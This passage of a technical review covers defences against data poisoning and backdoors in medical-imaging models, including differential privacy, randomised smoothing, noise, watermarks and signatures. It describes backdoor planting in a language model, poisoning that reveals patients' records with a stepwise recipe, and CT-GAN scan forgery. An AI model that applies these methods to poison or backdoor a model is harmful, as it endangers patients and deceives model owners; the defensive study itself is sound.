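They also tested PATE, a private method that splits the data among many "teacher" models and trains a "student" model on their votes. PATE resisted backdoors best with the noise switched off, and so without differential privacy, when it discarded images on which too few teachers agreed. The protection in this case came from splitting the data and filtering the votes. If the poisoned images are spread across 200 teachers, each teacher sees only a few of them, so the teachers are less likely to agree on the attacker's label.

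A more recent test used a much larger model, a language model with three billion parameters. *Amulet* (2025), which presents a software library for checking how defences affect other risks, describes a backdoor planted in this model with 67 records. DP-SGD suppressed the backdoor at an epsilon of 1 but lowered accuracy by 7.6 points from 95.8%. At an epsilon of 8, accuracy fell by at most 2.0 points. *Amulet* connects the result with the group privacy rule, but under that rule 67 records at an epsilon of 1 could still change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 10<sup>29</sup>. The rule therefore cannot explain the protection, and clipping and noise must have weakened this particular backdoor in some other way.

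In federated learning, each hospital trains on its own computers, so a malicious one can skip the private training it was told to run. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026) examines malicious participants who put backdoor samples in half of their local data, under privacy settings that call for an epsilon of 1. Without any other defence, the attack was much less successful when these participants ran DP-SGD as instructed than when they skipped it. A malicious hospital has no reason to run DP-SGD unless doing so helps it, which it may, because the noise can hide the statistical signs that a server looks for in poisoned updates. The server can clip each update itself instead of relying on the hospitals to do it, but it still has to tell poisoned updates from unusual ones.

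Other current work tries to replace these test results with proofs. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) develops guarantees against attacks that change both the training data and the image under test, as backdoor attacks do. Its experiments include DP-SGD models for CIFAR-10 and MNIST. Such a proof covers every attack up to a stated size, including attacks not yet devised, whereas the low success rates in the 2023 and 2025 tests apply only to the triggers the researchers tried.

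### Poisoning that exposes other people's records

An attacker can also poison a dataset to find out whose data it contains. In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) added eight poisoned images to the CIFAR-10 training set to target one photograph. This raised the detection rate of an earlier membership inference attack from 7% to 59%, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The attacker only had to contribute the images once and query the finished model.

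Their simplest example uses a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by a vote among the most similar training images. Suppose it counts five votes, and the attacker wants to know whether a patient's scan, correctly labelled "cancer", is in the training data:

1. The attacker adds four copies of the scan, two labelled "cancer" and two labelled "healthy".
2. They add a fifth, very slightly altered copy, also labelled "healthy".
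3. They ask the classifier to label the original scan.

If the patient's own record is in the data, the five closest matches are that record and the four exact copies, so "cancer" wins by three votes to two. If it is not, the altered copy is the fifth match and "healthy" wins by the same margin. The answer therefore shows with certainty whether the record is in the data, provided that no other scan in the dataset is as similar to the patient's as the altered copy.

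The attacker can apply the same principle to a neural network, even though it does not count votes, by making its answer depend as much as possible on the one record in question. Adding many correctly labelled copies of the scan would backfire, because the model would memorise the scan with or without the patient's own record, and the attacker could not tell whether that record was present.

The attack most affects the records that were previously safest. Poisoning can make an ordinary X-ray, like the second patient's in the previous section, as exposed as an unusual one. A hospital that measures each patient's leakage on clean data could therefore underestimate the risk if one of its contributors is malicious.

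The method also works on text. Tramèr and colleagues added 64 poisoned sentences to a language model's training data, which cut the median number of guesses needed to find a secret six-digit number from 9,018 to 230. In another test, an attacker who supplied half the training data cut the error rate of membership inference across all the other party's records by a factor of eight. This could realistically happen when two hospitals train a model together. Secure aggregation, which Raggio and colleagues used to hide each centre's updates, does not prevent it, because a malicious hospital can follow the protocol exactly while training on harmful data.

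Differential privacy limits this attack. Its definition covers every pair of datasets that differ in one record, including pairs that already contain the attacker's poison. The previous section's limits on detection therefore hold however many poisoned records the attacker adds. They hold even if the attacker adds copies of the patient's scan, because those copies are in both datasets and only the patient's own record differs. The limits are much tighter at a low epsilon, so a hospital that expects malicious contributors has another reason to choose one.

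## Random noise used to weaken hidden triggers

A developer can also resist poisoning by adding noise to the training images instead of the training updates. This noise can be far weaker than the noise needed to protect a patient's privacy, because many poisoned images depend on a faint pattern that small pixel changes disrupt. It therefore gives much less protection against a large, visible trigger.

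### Mixing images before adding noise

*DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) adapts InstaHide, the broken scheme for hiding private images, into a defence against poisoning. Like InstaHide, it mixes several training images and their labels, but it gives each image equal weight. It then adds random noise to each pixel instead of randomly flipping its sign. The noise is drawn from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails than a bell curve.

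Mixing training images dilutes the effect of a poisoned one. In an average of four images, a trigger from one of them keeps only a quarter of its contrast, and the other three usually have correct labels.

Most experiments tested mixing without noise, mainly on CIFAR-10 photographs. The next table shows how often each attack succeeded, averaged over 20 runs. CutMix, a related method, pastes a piece of one image onto another instead of averaging the two.

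| Attack | No defence | Averaging | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch on 10% of one class | 45.6% | 23.9% | 7.0% |
| Visible patch on all of one class | 98.3% | 99.8% | 14.1% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 60% | 20% | 10% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 65% | 25% | 15% |
| Feature collision | 80% | 5% | 5% |
| Convex polytope, a sturdier form of feature collision | 95% | 70% | 50% |

Averaging failed when every image in a class had the patch, because the patch then reliably identified the class. CutMix often pastes a piece that does not include the patch, so the model has to learn what the class looks like. In that test, CutMix also raised accuracy on clean images from 85.0% to 94.2%, while averaging raised it only to 85.3%. When 10% of the class had the patch, neither method reduced accuracy.

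Borgnia and colleagues tested the noise itself only against gradient matching, an attack that alters 1% of the training images almost invisibly to make the model misclassify one chosen image. Averaging four images, without noise, limited the attack's success rate to 5% when the attacker did not know about the defence, but the rate was 55% when the attacker designed the poison to account for it. MaxUp, which makes several altered versions of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss, worked best against this second attacker and reduced the success rate to 20%. Also adding Laplace noise with a scale of 16 of 255 brightness levels stopped the attack completely.

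The study also reports that gradient matching succeeded 86% of the time against DP-SGD. That comparison is unfair because Borgnia and colleagues clipped the combined gradient of each batch instead of each record's gradient, so a poisoned record could still dominate its batch. Mixing has been less effective against later attacks. *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024) reports that this type of defence lowered the success of a newer backdoor but also reduced accuracy somewhat, and that a strengthened version of the attack was more successful.

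### What the privacy guarantee covers

DP-InstaHide has a proof of differential privacy, which InstaHide lacked. Suppose the program makes $T$ mixtures of $k$ images each from a dataset of $n$ images, and adds Laplace noise of scale $\sigma$. The whole set of mixtures is then differentially private with a delta of zero and

$$\epsilon = T \ln\left(1 + \frac{k}{n}\left(e^{1/(k\sigma)} - 1\right)\right) \le \frac{T}{k\sigma}.$$

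The guarantee protects one training image and extends to any model trained on the mixtures. Mixing four images by averaging them makes the upper limit on the right four times smaller than it would be with noise alone.

The formula assumes that the differences between any two images, added up over all pixels, total at most 1. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, so two of them can differ by up to 3,072. With 50,000 images, 50,000 mixtures of four and noise of 16 brightness levels, epsilon is about 210 without correcting for this difference in scale and over 600 million with the correction. Neither value gives patients meaningful protection or limits what a single poisoned image could do.

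Borgnia and colleagues found that the theory predicted the success of their defence surprisingly well as they varied the noise and the number of images in each mixture. At best, this shows that the formula ranks the settings correctly. As with DP-SGD, the measured protection is much stronger than the guarantee can explain.

### A vote among models trained on noisy copies

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee aimed directly at poisoning. Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, used it to prove that backdoor patterns below a certain size cannot change a prediction:

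1. The program makes many copies of the training set, typically 1,000, and adds fresh Gaussian noise to every image in every copy.
2. It trains a separate model on each copy, which is expensive for neural networks.
3. It runs a new image through every model, first adding a noise pattern that is fixed for each model. Without this step the models do poorly, because they have only learned from noisy images.
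4. It returns the answer with the most votes.

The size of a pattern is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. If the patterns in the poisoned images are $\delta_1, \delta_2$ and so on, the vote cannot change as long as

$$\sqrt{\sum_i \|\delta_i\|^2} < \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

The right-hand side is the certified radius. $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the vote shares of the winner and the runner-up, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a share into a number of standard deviations.

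Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and the vote shares are 0.9 and 0.1. The inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, so the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. If each pattern has size 0.1, then 41 poisoned images have a combined size of 0.1 × √41, which is just below the radius. The certificate therefore covers at most 41 such images.

The formula uses the vote shares that an unlimited number of models would produce. If 900 out of 1,000 models vote for the winner, the lower bound on its true share is about 0.87 at 99.9% confidence. With this bound in the formula, the radius falls to about 0.56 and the number of poisoned images to about 30.

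More noise enlarges the certified radius for a given vote, but it also makes the models less accurate and the vote closer. Weber and colleagues found that stronger noise certified fewer predictions at small radii and more at large ones.

The next table gives their results for a trigger of size 0.1 that changes a single value. The last two columns count only the inputs on which the trigger fooled an ordinary model. ImageNette is a set of larger photographs in ten classes, and Spambase is a set of emails, each described by 57 numbers. The Spambase model was a nearest-neighbour classifier, so the program can calculate the vote exactly without training many models.

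| Dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary model | Clean accuracy, RAB | Correct despite trigger | Certified correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.7% | 92.6% | 41.2% | 23.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.9% | 56.7% | 42.9% | 24.5% |
| ImageNette | 93.0% | 91.6% | 38.6% | 15.9% |
| Spambase | 98.7% | 98.4% | 54.6% | 36.4% |

On ImageNette, a faint pattern spread over the whole image reduced the certified share to 9.2%. RAB misclassified most triggered images even when its predictions did not have to be certified. A method that finds and removes poisoned images did better on MNIST, with 64.3% correct, but it has no guarantee. The experiments were also small, as Weber and colleagues adapted pretrained models with only 0.1% of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 training images, or about 60 and 50 images respectively. Training the models with differential privacy did not significantly raise the certified share.

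### What the certificate leaves out

A pattern of size 0.1 is tiny, equivalent to changing one pixel by a tenth of the range from black to white. A white 4 × 4 square on a black background has a size of 4, so adding that trigger to even one image far exceeds the radius of 0.64.

The attacker can also poison more images. For 250 images with that white square, the combined size is about 63. At the same vote shares, the noise would need a standard deviation about 49 times the full brightness range, and no model could learn from such images.

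The certificate also does not cover wrong labels. It compares the models with ones trained on clean images with the same labels, so both sets of models learn any labelling errors. It shows only that the models give the new image the same answer as they would have given without the patterns in the training data, so a trigger on that image could still be harmful.

### Noise fitted to each image

The same amount of noise does more harm in some parts of an image than in others. Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, therefore calculated a separate noise pattern for each training image. After five passes through the data, their program looks for the noise $\eta$ that minimises

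$$D_{KL}\big(f(x+\eta)\,\|\,f(x)\big) - \lambda\|\eta\|,$$

changing no pixel by more than 16 of 255 brightness levels. The first term measures how much the noise changes the model's predictions for image $x$, and the second rewards larger noise. The program keeps this "friendly" noise for the rest of training and adds fresh random noise on every pass.

| Attack | Success, undefended | Success, defended | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, defended |
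|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 75% | 0% | 93.5% | 91.5% |
| MetaPoison | 45% | 20% | 87.6% | 90.8% |
| Sleeper Agent | 91.7% | 31.2% | 93.4% | 91.3% |
| Bullseye polytope | 100% | 35% | 92.1% | 79.4% |
| Feature collision | 100% | 30% | 92.1% | 79.1% |

Sleeper Agent plants a backdoor, and the other attacks make the model misclassify a chosen image. The defended model's accuracy is higher against MetaPoison because the undefended model was trained without the usual random flips and crops, not because of the noise. In the last two rows, the developer retrained only the final layer of an existing network that the attacker also had. The defence lowered accuracy by about 13 points there, which would be a serious loss in a diagnostic model.

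The fitted noise may matter less than its name suggests. Against gradient matching, plain random noise drawn evenly from −32 to 32 brightness levels also reduced attack success to 0%, with 91.6% accuracy. Gaussian noise alone gave 89.5% accuracy, so the fitted noise helped more in that case. Each figure comes from only 20 poisoned datasets.

Liu and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot plan for random noise because there are too many possible patterns. When they adapted the Sleeper Agent attack to the defence, the attack's success rate rose from 21.5% to about 31%, a difference within the margin of error. In the same comparison, strong augmentation of the kind Borgnia and colleagues proposed only reduced Sleeper Agent's success rate from 83.5% to 69.8%. Friendly noise is meant for faint patterns, and its designers expect people or filtering programs to catch conspicuous ones.

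Some poisons still work after the pixels are changed. In *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* (2024), an attack still had a 90% success rate after a Gaussian transformation of the training images. JPEG compression reduced that rate to almost zero but lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 83.6%. *ECLIPSE* (2024) adds enough Gaussian noise to absorb the poison, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. A hospital using this method would have to check that the diffusion model did not also remove small findings or add false ones.

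### Newer certificates

In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) try to certify robustness against more and larger trigger patterns. They add noise and also train each model on a small random sample of the data. Suppose 1,000 of 50,000 images are poisoned and each model trains on 100 images. Each sample then contains two poisoned images on average, while every RAB model trains on all 1,000, so the noise has to mask much less poisoned data.

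The improvement was large on MNIST-17, where the model only has to tell ones from sevens. For patterns of size 1, RAB certified almost nothing once more than 0.5% of the training images were poisoned, while the new method certified over 45% of predictions with 2% poisoned. The new method also covers a trigger on the test image. The method needed 10,000 models for MNIST.

Noise added little protection against larger patterns. On MNIST, once the attacker could make a change of size 2 to each image, equivalent to turning four pixels from black to white, the certificate was almost the same as for sampling without noise. Rose and Oprea also address wrong labels by changing some labels at random. This helped only on the two datasets with two classes, while with ten classes it harmed learning more than it helped.

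*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* describes another combined defence, which splits the training data into, for example, 100 parts, trains one model on each, and adds noise to the image being classified. Twenty poisoned records can affect at most 20 of the 100 models, whatever the trigger looks like, and the noise limits the effect of small changes to the image. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) extends smoothing to text, for developers who fine-tune a language model that may already contain a backdoor.

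### Evidence from medical data

The main studies of DP-InstaHide, RAB and friendly noise did not test medical images. The closest biomedical evidence comes from *Active Poisoning* (2024), which planted backdoors in systems that interpret electrical signals from the brain. Several standard alterations, including adding noise to the training signals, generally had no significant effect on the attacks across four datasets.

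*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) covers a related attack that alters X-rays at the time of diagnosis rather than the training data. Blurring the image with a Gaussian filter raised the model's AUROC only from 44.4% to 45.8%, still worse than random guessing. Training on altered X-rays raised it to 53.6%.

Scans may also tolerate less noise than photographs, because a sign of disease can be as faint as a trigger. For example, a nodule that covers 5 × 5 pixels and is brighter than its surroundings by a tenth of the brightness range has a size of 0.5, measured in the same way as a trigger's. With the noise from the worked example, even the best possible detector, given the nodule's location, could tell a single noisy scan with the nodule from one without it only 69% of the time. A vote share of 69% gives a certified radius of 0.25, enough to cover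 six poisoned images with patterns of size 0.1.

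## Watermarks that break when a scan is altered

Adding noise during training is meant to make poisoned scans harmless while leaving them in the dataset. A hospital can also use a fragile watermark or a digital signature to check every scan before training and reject any that someone has altered.

### The CT-GAN attack

*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) presents a program that adds lung nodules to CT scans or removes them. It uses generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes images and another learns to tell them from real ones. The program cuts out a cube of 32 × 32 × 32 voxels, blanks the middle 16 × 16 × 16, and fills the gap to match the surrounding tissue. It uses one GAN, trained on nodules 10 to 16 millimetres across, to add cancer and another, trained on benign specks under 3 millimetres, to remove it. It then adds noise that matches the scanner's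 and pastes the cube back. The process is automatic and takes milliseconds.

Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years' experience, each read 80 scans without knowing about the attack. Thirty scans had nodules added, 30 had nodules removed and 20 were genuine. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with added nodules and called 94% of those with removed nodules healthy, although the paper's patient-by-patient results give 90% for removals. After a warning, they read 20 more scans and still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with added nodules and 87% of those with removed ones, though each of these two figures comes from only 15 readings.

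A prize-winning screening program did no better, finding cancer in all 30 patients with added nodules and missing it in 26 of the 30 with removed nodules. When the team used a cruder method, pasting ready-made nodules into ten scans, one radiologist identified all ten but also mistook three of ten genuine scans for fakes.

With a hospital's permission, the team also tested whether an attacker could reach the scans. They entered the radiology department at night, when cleaners opened the doors, and took 30 seconds to connect a small computer between a CT scanner's workstation and the archive network. The computer intercepted an unencrypted scan of a medical dummy. The archive's software supplier, which had over 2,000 installations, said its hospitals did not encrypt this traffic because doing so was "not common practice".

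Mirsky and colleagues mainly studied misdiagnosis, but the altered scans could also poison a model trained on them. A radiologist who believes an added nodule is real will label the scan as cancer, so both a false image and a false label may enter the next training set.

### Where the hospital has to mark and check

A watermark can reveal a CT-GAN forgery only if the hospital marks the scan before the attack and checks it afterwards. If the scanner's workstation marks each scan before sending it, an altered scan will fail a check on the radiologist's computer. If the archive server adds the mark, the altered scan will pass, because the team's computer sat between the scanner and the archive and could have changed the scan before it was marked. Malware in the radiologist's viewing program could also evade the check by altering the scan afterwards.

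CT-GAN alters the files that scanning equipment produces, so a watermark added at the scanner can help. *Medical Device Image Tampering* (2019), a briefing from the US health department (HHS), wrongly describes CT-GAN as software that tampers with the equipment itself. The workstation that adds the mark also has to be secure, because an attacker who controls it can alter a scan before the mark is added. Mirsky and colleagues list known flaws in such workstations, including passwords written into the software.

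Forgeries are harder to detect without a watermark. One method looks for breaks in the noise pattern a camera leaves in its pictures. It did not work on the team's altered CT scans without adaptation, because the calculation that builds a CT image changes the noise.

### How a fragile, reversible watermark works

A reversible watermark lets the receiver remove the mark and recover the original image. Lakshmi Priya and Sadasivam (2015), in *Protection of Health Imagery by Region Based Lossless Reversible Watermarking Scheme*, tested one on 25 medical images. In outline, it works as follows:

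1. The user outlines the diagnostic region, the part of the scan that matters for the diagnosis. The program makes a compressed copy of this region that loses no detail.
2. The program divides the region into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels. For each block it computes the average brightness and a hash, a code that changes unpredictably if any pixel changes.
3. It uses a private key to turn the hashes into a digital signature.
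4. It writes the compressed copy, the averages and the signature into low-order bits of the image, and records in a map which bits it had to change.
5. The receiver's program reads the mark, uses the map to put the changed bits back, and checks the signature against newly computed hashes.
6. If the check fails, the program compares the block averages to find the altered blocks and replaces those blocks from the compressed copy.

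The map makes the mark reversible. If four pixels have the low-order bits 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the mark needs 0, 0, 1 and 0, the program writes the mark and records 1, 0, 0 and 1 in the map, where 1 means the bit changed. The receiver then flips the first and fourth bits to restore the original values.

The map also takes up space. Lakshmi Priya and Sadasivam put the main mark in the second-lowest bit of each pixel and the compressed map in the lowest, but their extraction steps do not restore the original lowest bits. Other methods make room by compressing the data or predicting each value from its neighbours. *Reversible Watermarking for Electrocardiogram Protection* (2025) applies four of these methods to heart recordings. If the marked signal has changed at all, the check fails; otherwise, the receiver recovers the exact original.

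A more serious weakness of the 2015 scheme is that the receiver checks the signature with a public key taken from the watermark itself. An attacker could alter the scan, sign it with their own private key and hide the matching public key in the image. To prevent this, the receiver has to get the scanner's public key from a trusted source.

Eswaraiah and Sreenivasa Reddy (2014), in *Medical Image Watermarking Technique for Accurate Tamper Detection in ROI*, leave the diagnostic region untouched. They hide a hash of the region in the outer three lines of pixels and a full copy of the region in the background. Each 4 × 4 block of the region needs an 8 × 8 block of background, so the region can cover at most about a fifth of the image. That may be too little for a chest scan in which both lungs matter.

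They also point out that comparing block averages can miss an edit, because the pixels in a block can change while their average stays the same. Their scheme therefore also compares the variance, which measures how far the pixel values spread around the average. But swapping two pixels within a block changes neither figure. The hash of the whole region would still reveal the swap, but the program could not identify which block to repair.

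### How much the mark changes the image

An 8-bit pixel has a value from 0 to 255. Replacing its lowest bit with a random bit changes that value by 1 half the time, so the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared changes, is 0.5.

Researchers usually convert this into the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), measured in decibels (dB), where a higher figure means less distortion. With the formula that Bistroń, Żurada and Piotrowski (2026), in *Deep Learning for Image Watermarking*, give, the result for an 8-bit image is

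$$\text{PSNR} = 20 \log_{10}\left(\frac{255}{\sqrt{0.5}}\right) \approx 51 \text{ dB}.$$

Published schemes come close to this figure. Lakshmi Priya and Sadasivam report averages of 54.8 dB for a CT scan, 53.4 dB for an MRI scan and 45.7 dB for a PET scan. The PET image was only 128 × 128 pixels, so the mark took up a larger share of it. *A fast and semi-fragile high-capacity digital watermarking system for MRI images* (2026) reports more than 50 dB for almost all its images.

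PSNR averages error over the whole image, so a small but harmful change can still score well. If CT-GAN brightened a cube of 16 × 16 × 16 voxels by a fifth of the brightness range, in a scan of 512 × 512 × 600 voxels, the altered scan would have a PSNR of about 60 dB. That is better than the watermark's 51 dB, yet the patient would now appear to have a tumour. For the same reason, PSNR cannot show whether a watermark harms a diagnostic model. Mirsky and colleagues found no medical product that used watermarks, and suggested that concern about added noise might be the reason.

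### How often an altered block passes

The 2015 scheme uses a full SHA-256 hash, which is 256 bits long, but an 8 × 8 block has only 64 lowest bits. Storing a separate code in every block therefore requires a shorter code. A 16-bit code has 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, possible values, so an altered block has a 1 in 65,536 chance of matching its old code.

This is enough to catch CT-GAN. A cube 16 voxels wide covers at least four blocks in each of 16 slices, and the chance that all 64 altered blocks pass is practically zero. Very small edits are more likely to pass. If an attacker altered one block in each of a million scans, about 15 would pass.

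These odds assume that the attacker cannot calculate the codes. Eswaraiah and Sreenivasa Reddy describe an earlier scheme that uses a cyclic redundancy check (CRC), a code designed to catch transmission errors. Anyone can compute a CRC that has no secret key, so an attacker could edit a block and update its code to match. A keyed code prevents this, but it should also cover the block's position and the scan's identity. Otherwise, the attacker could copy a block and its valid code from elsewhere in the scan or from another patient's scan.

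### Zero-watermarking

Zero-watermarking leaves the image unchanged and stores the information needed to check it separately. *From Pixel Modification to Generative Synthesis* (2026) describes the usual method. A program extracts features that survive ordinary processing, converts them into a string of bits and combines the string with the owner's mark to make a key. If the features are 1011 and the mark is 0110, the program writes 1 wherever the two differ and 0 elsewhere, then stores the result, 1101. To check the image later, the program extracts the features again and combines them with 1101 in the same way, which gives 0110 if the features have not changed.

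In *Zero Watermarking*, Roček, Javorník and colleagues (2021) assessed such methods on a large database of medical images for protecting integrity and proving authorship. The two purposes need different features. Features that survive compression and small edits are good for proving authorship but, like a robust watermark, may not reveal a fake nodule.

Suppose a program divides a 512 × 512 slice into an 8 × 8 grid and records whether each cell is brighter than the slice as a whole. Each cell covers 4,096 pixels. A fake nodule of 16 × 16 pixels that is 51 levels brighter than the tissue it replaces raises the cell's average by only about 3 levels. Unless the cell was already close to the threshold, its bit stays the same and the check passes.

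The owner also has to keep the key safe and prove when they made it. Anyone with a copy of the scan could make another key that links the image to their own mark.

### Signatures, dataset hashes and provenance records

Mirsky and colleagues think the best way to detect an attack like CT-GAN is to have the scanner digitally sign each scan. The scanner computes a hash of the scan and signs it with a private key, and the radiologist's viewing program checks the signature with the matching public key. Changing a single bit of the signed data makes the check fail. The DICOM format already has a place for signatures, and some archive suppliers offered the feature in 2019, but the team had not seen a hospital archive using it.

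A signature can be lost when a research team strips a DICOM header or converts the scan to another format. A watermark remains as long as the new file keeps the exact pixel values. A hospital can work around this by checking the signature before de-identification and then signing the new file.

A watermark can also show where an image has changed, as can a signature that covers a list of block hashes stored beside the image. For a 512 × 512 slice with two bytes per pixel, storing a full SHA-256 hash for every 8 × 8 block would add about a quarter to the file size. Since both methods can locate changes, the watermark's main advantage is that it survives the removal of the header.

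A hash of the whole dataset reveals when someone has left out scans or changed a label in a separate spreadsheet, which signing each scan separately does not. *Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) uses a Merkle tree, which starts with one hash for each record, covering its identifier, label and files. The program repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until one remains. Changing any label changes that final hash. With about 9,600 records, checking a single record against the final hash requires about 14 other hashes instead of the whole dataset.

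A provenance record lists where data came from and what people later did to them. The C2PA standard attaches a signed record of this kind to photographs, video and other media files. If each person signs their own entries, the record shows who is responsible for each entry, but it does not prove that the entry is true.

| Method | What a successful check shows | Changes pixels | Works after header removal | Locates a change |
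|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile watermark | The pixels are the same as at marking | Yes, often reversibly | Yes | To a block |
| Zero-watermark | The main features match the stored key | No | Yes | Usually not |
| Digital signature | The key holder signed exactly these data | No | Usually not | Only with signed block hashes |
| Dataset hash | Files and labels match the recorded set | No | Only if computed afterwards | To a record |
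| Signed provenance record | Who reported each step | No | If stored separately | To a step |

Robust watermarks can help trace data after they leave a repository. *Data-derived Identity Verification as a principle* (Cordier, Benton and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that hides the recipient's identity in every file of each copy of AI-READI, a US diabetes dataset. If a copy leaks, the publisher can identify its recipient. The system has marked more than 900 copies containing 160 million files. The team tests whether the marks survive attempts to remove them, not whether they reveal tampering or poisoning. Because every recipient's files differ slightly, one published hash cannot verify all the copies.

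In May 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *AI Data Security* with the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance advises organisations to track where their training data come from, use cryptographic hashes to check that the data are intact, and digitally sign the original data and every later revision.

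### Tests against poisoned data

*Securing AI-Driven Systems for Environmental Sustainability in IoT Applications* (Alsalem, 2026) reports the most direct test of keeping forged data out of training, using weather and pollution readings. In its scheme, a sensor attaches a message authentication code to each reading. This works like a signature, except that the sensor and the server share one secret key. The code covers the sensor's identity, the time, a counter and the reading. The server accepts a message only if the code is correct and the counter is higher than the last one it accepted, which stops an attacker from reusing an old reading. In a software test, the server accepted all 5,000 genuine messages and rejected all 20,000 that were forged, altered or repeated.

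Alsalem then trained a model to forecast air pollution in Beijing and added half as many forged readings as genuine ones. The table shows how much the forecast error increased compared with clean data. The value filter rejects readings that look unusual.

| Defence | Forgeries that resemble normal data | Forgeries designed to pass the filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 46% |
| Value filter | 26% | 104% |
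| Authentication | 0% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, because an attacker without the key cannot get forged readings into the training set. The filter's failure is more informative, since it discarded genuine pollution peaks and kept forgeries that looked normal. A hospital that rejects unusual-looking scans could lose its rare cases in the same way.

Authentication did not stop an attacker with stolen keys. When the attacker controlled 10 of the 20 sensors, the server accepted their forged readings and the forecast error rose by about 5%. Alsalem also found serious mistakes in the original software. For example, the sensor and the server shortened the codes differently, so a genuine message could fail the check.

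Dahme studied wrong labels in a set of about 9,600 vehicle recordings. Relabelling 48 truck recordings as cars led the model to mistake 95.7% of trucks for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks make up less than 3% of the recordings, so misclassifying every truck would lower overall accuracy by less than 3 points. A hospital that checks only overall accuracy could likewise miss an attack that mislabels cases of a rare disease.

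However, the size of the effect is uncertain. If the clean model had recognised almost every truck, the attack should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points. Accuracy did not fall, so the clean model may already have been misclassifying many trucks, although Dahme reports that it mistook almost none for cars.

As a defence, Dahme proposes signing the output of each stage of data preparation and checking the Merkle tree before training. The paper reports only one result for this defence, which is that the program stops with an error message when it receives a poisoned list of labels. The paper also has a table of which controls would catch which attacks, but it did not test them.

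Neither study used watermarked images. Lakshmi Priya and Sadasivam designed their watermark for sending scans between doctors, not for filtering training data, and so did Eswaraiah and Sreenivasa Reddy. To test a watermark as a poison filter, researchers could mark a set of scans, poison some of them, discard those that fail the check and train a model on the rest. If the mark worked as designed, the result would be as predictable as Alsalem's zeros.

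Old scans without a watermark are a bigger practical problem. A hospital that rejects them may lose years of data, but if it accepts them, an attacker can alter a marked scan, erase what remains of the mark and pass the scan off as an old one.

### Poisoned data that pass the check

A signature, like a watermark, does not reveal changes that a contributor made before applying it. The feature collision attack is especially hard to notice at that stage because the scan looks normal and has a correct label. The signature at least identifies the contributor if someone discovers the poisoning later.

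A watermark in the pixels does not protect a label stored elsewhere. A dataset hash detects changes made to a label after the hospital computes the hash, but not a diagnosis that was already wrong. The person who signs a wrong label may be honest, like the radiologists who were misled by scans altered with CT-GAN.

An insider with the key can defeat a signature as easily as a watermark. Mirsky and colleagues cite a 2018 report that attributes 56% of cyber attacks on health care to internal threats. Keeping the key in a protected chip inside the scanner makes it harder to copy, but someone who controls the scanner may still be able to get false scans signed. An insider can also substitute a genuine, correctly signed scan from another patient or an earlier date. To detect this, the signature has to cover the patient's identity and the date, and the receiving program has to check both against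 the patient's record.

Harmless changes also break fragile watermarks. A training program that shrinks a scan from 512 × 512 to 224 × 224 pixels typically replaces the original pixels with weighted averages, which destroys the hidden codes. The hospital therefore has to check the full-size scan first, then compute a new hash or signature for the smaller version.

Semi-fragile watermarks avoid some of these false alarms. According to Bistroń and colleagues, they usually survive ordinary processing but not stronger or deliberate changes. However, a mark that survives compression or slight blurring may also survive a backdoor trigger that changes the pixels just as little.

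## Dataset watermarks that leave a trace in the trained model

A hospital that publishes scans for research may later suspect that a company has trained a commercial model on them. The company sells access to the model but keeps its training files private, so the hospital cannot check them for a mark. It needs a dataset watermark, which changes the trained model in a way the hospital can test for. An ordinary image watermark rarely leaves a usable trace in the model because it doesn't help the model predict the label.

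### Radioactive data

*Radioactive data* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2020) presents a method named after the radioactive tracers used in medicine. The method relies on the last layer of an image classifier. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of numbers called features (512 of them in ResNet-18, a common network). The last layer has a list of 512 weights for each class and picks the class whose weights best match the features. Each of these lists defines a direction in a 512-dimensional space.

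1. The owner picks a random secret direction $u$ for each class.
2. The owner slightly alters some images in the class so that their features shift along $u$, and leaves the labels alone.
3. The owner publishes the dataset.
4. To test a suspect model, the owner measures how far its weights for each class lean towards $u$.

In the second step, a program searches for the altered image $\tilde x$ that minimises

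$$-(\phi(\tilde x)-\phi(x))^\top u + \lambda_1\|\tilde x-x\| + \lambda_2\|\phi(\tilde x)-\phi(x)\|,$$

where $x$ is the original image and $\phi$ computes the features. The first term rewards a shift along $u$. The other two keep the pixels and the features close to the original.

Many images in the class now share the same small shift, so training pulls the weights for that class towards $u$. For a model that never saw the marked images, $u$ is a random direction, and two random directions in 512 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. The cosine between them, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones, averages 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.044. A cosine of 0.2 or more would occur by chance about once in 400,000 times. That probability is the p-value, and the owner combines the p-values from all the classes into one.

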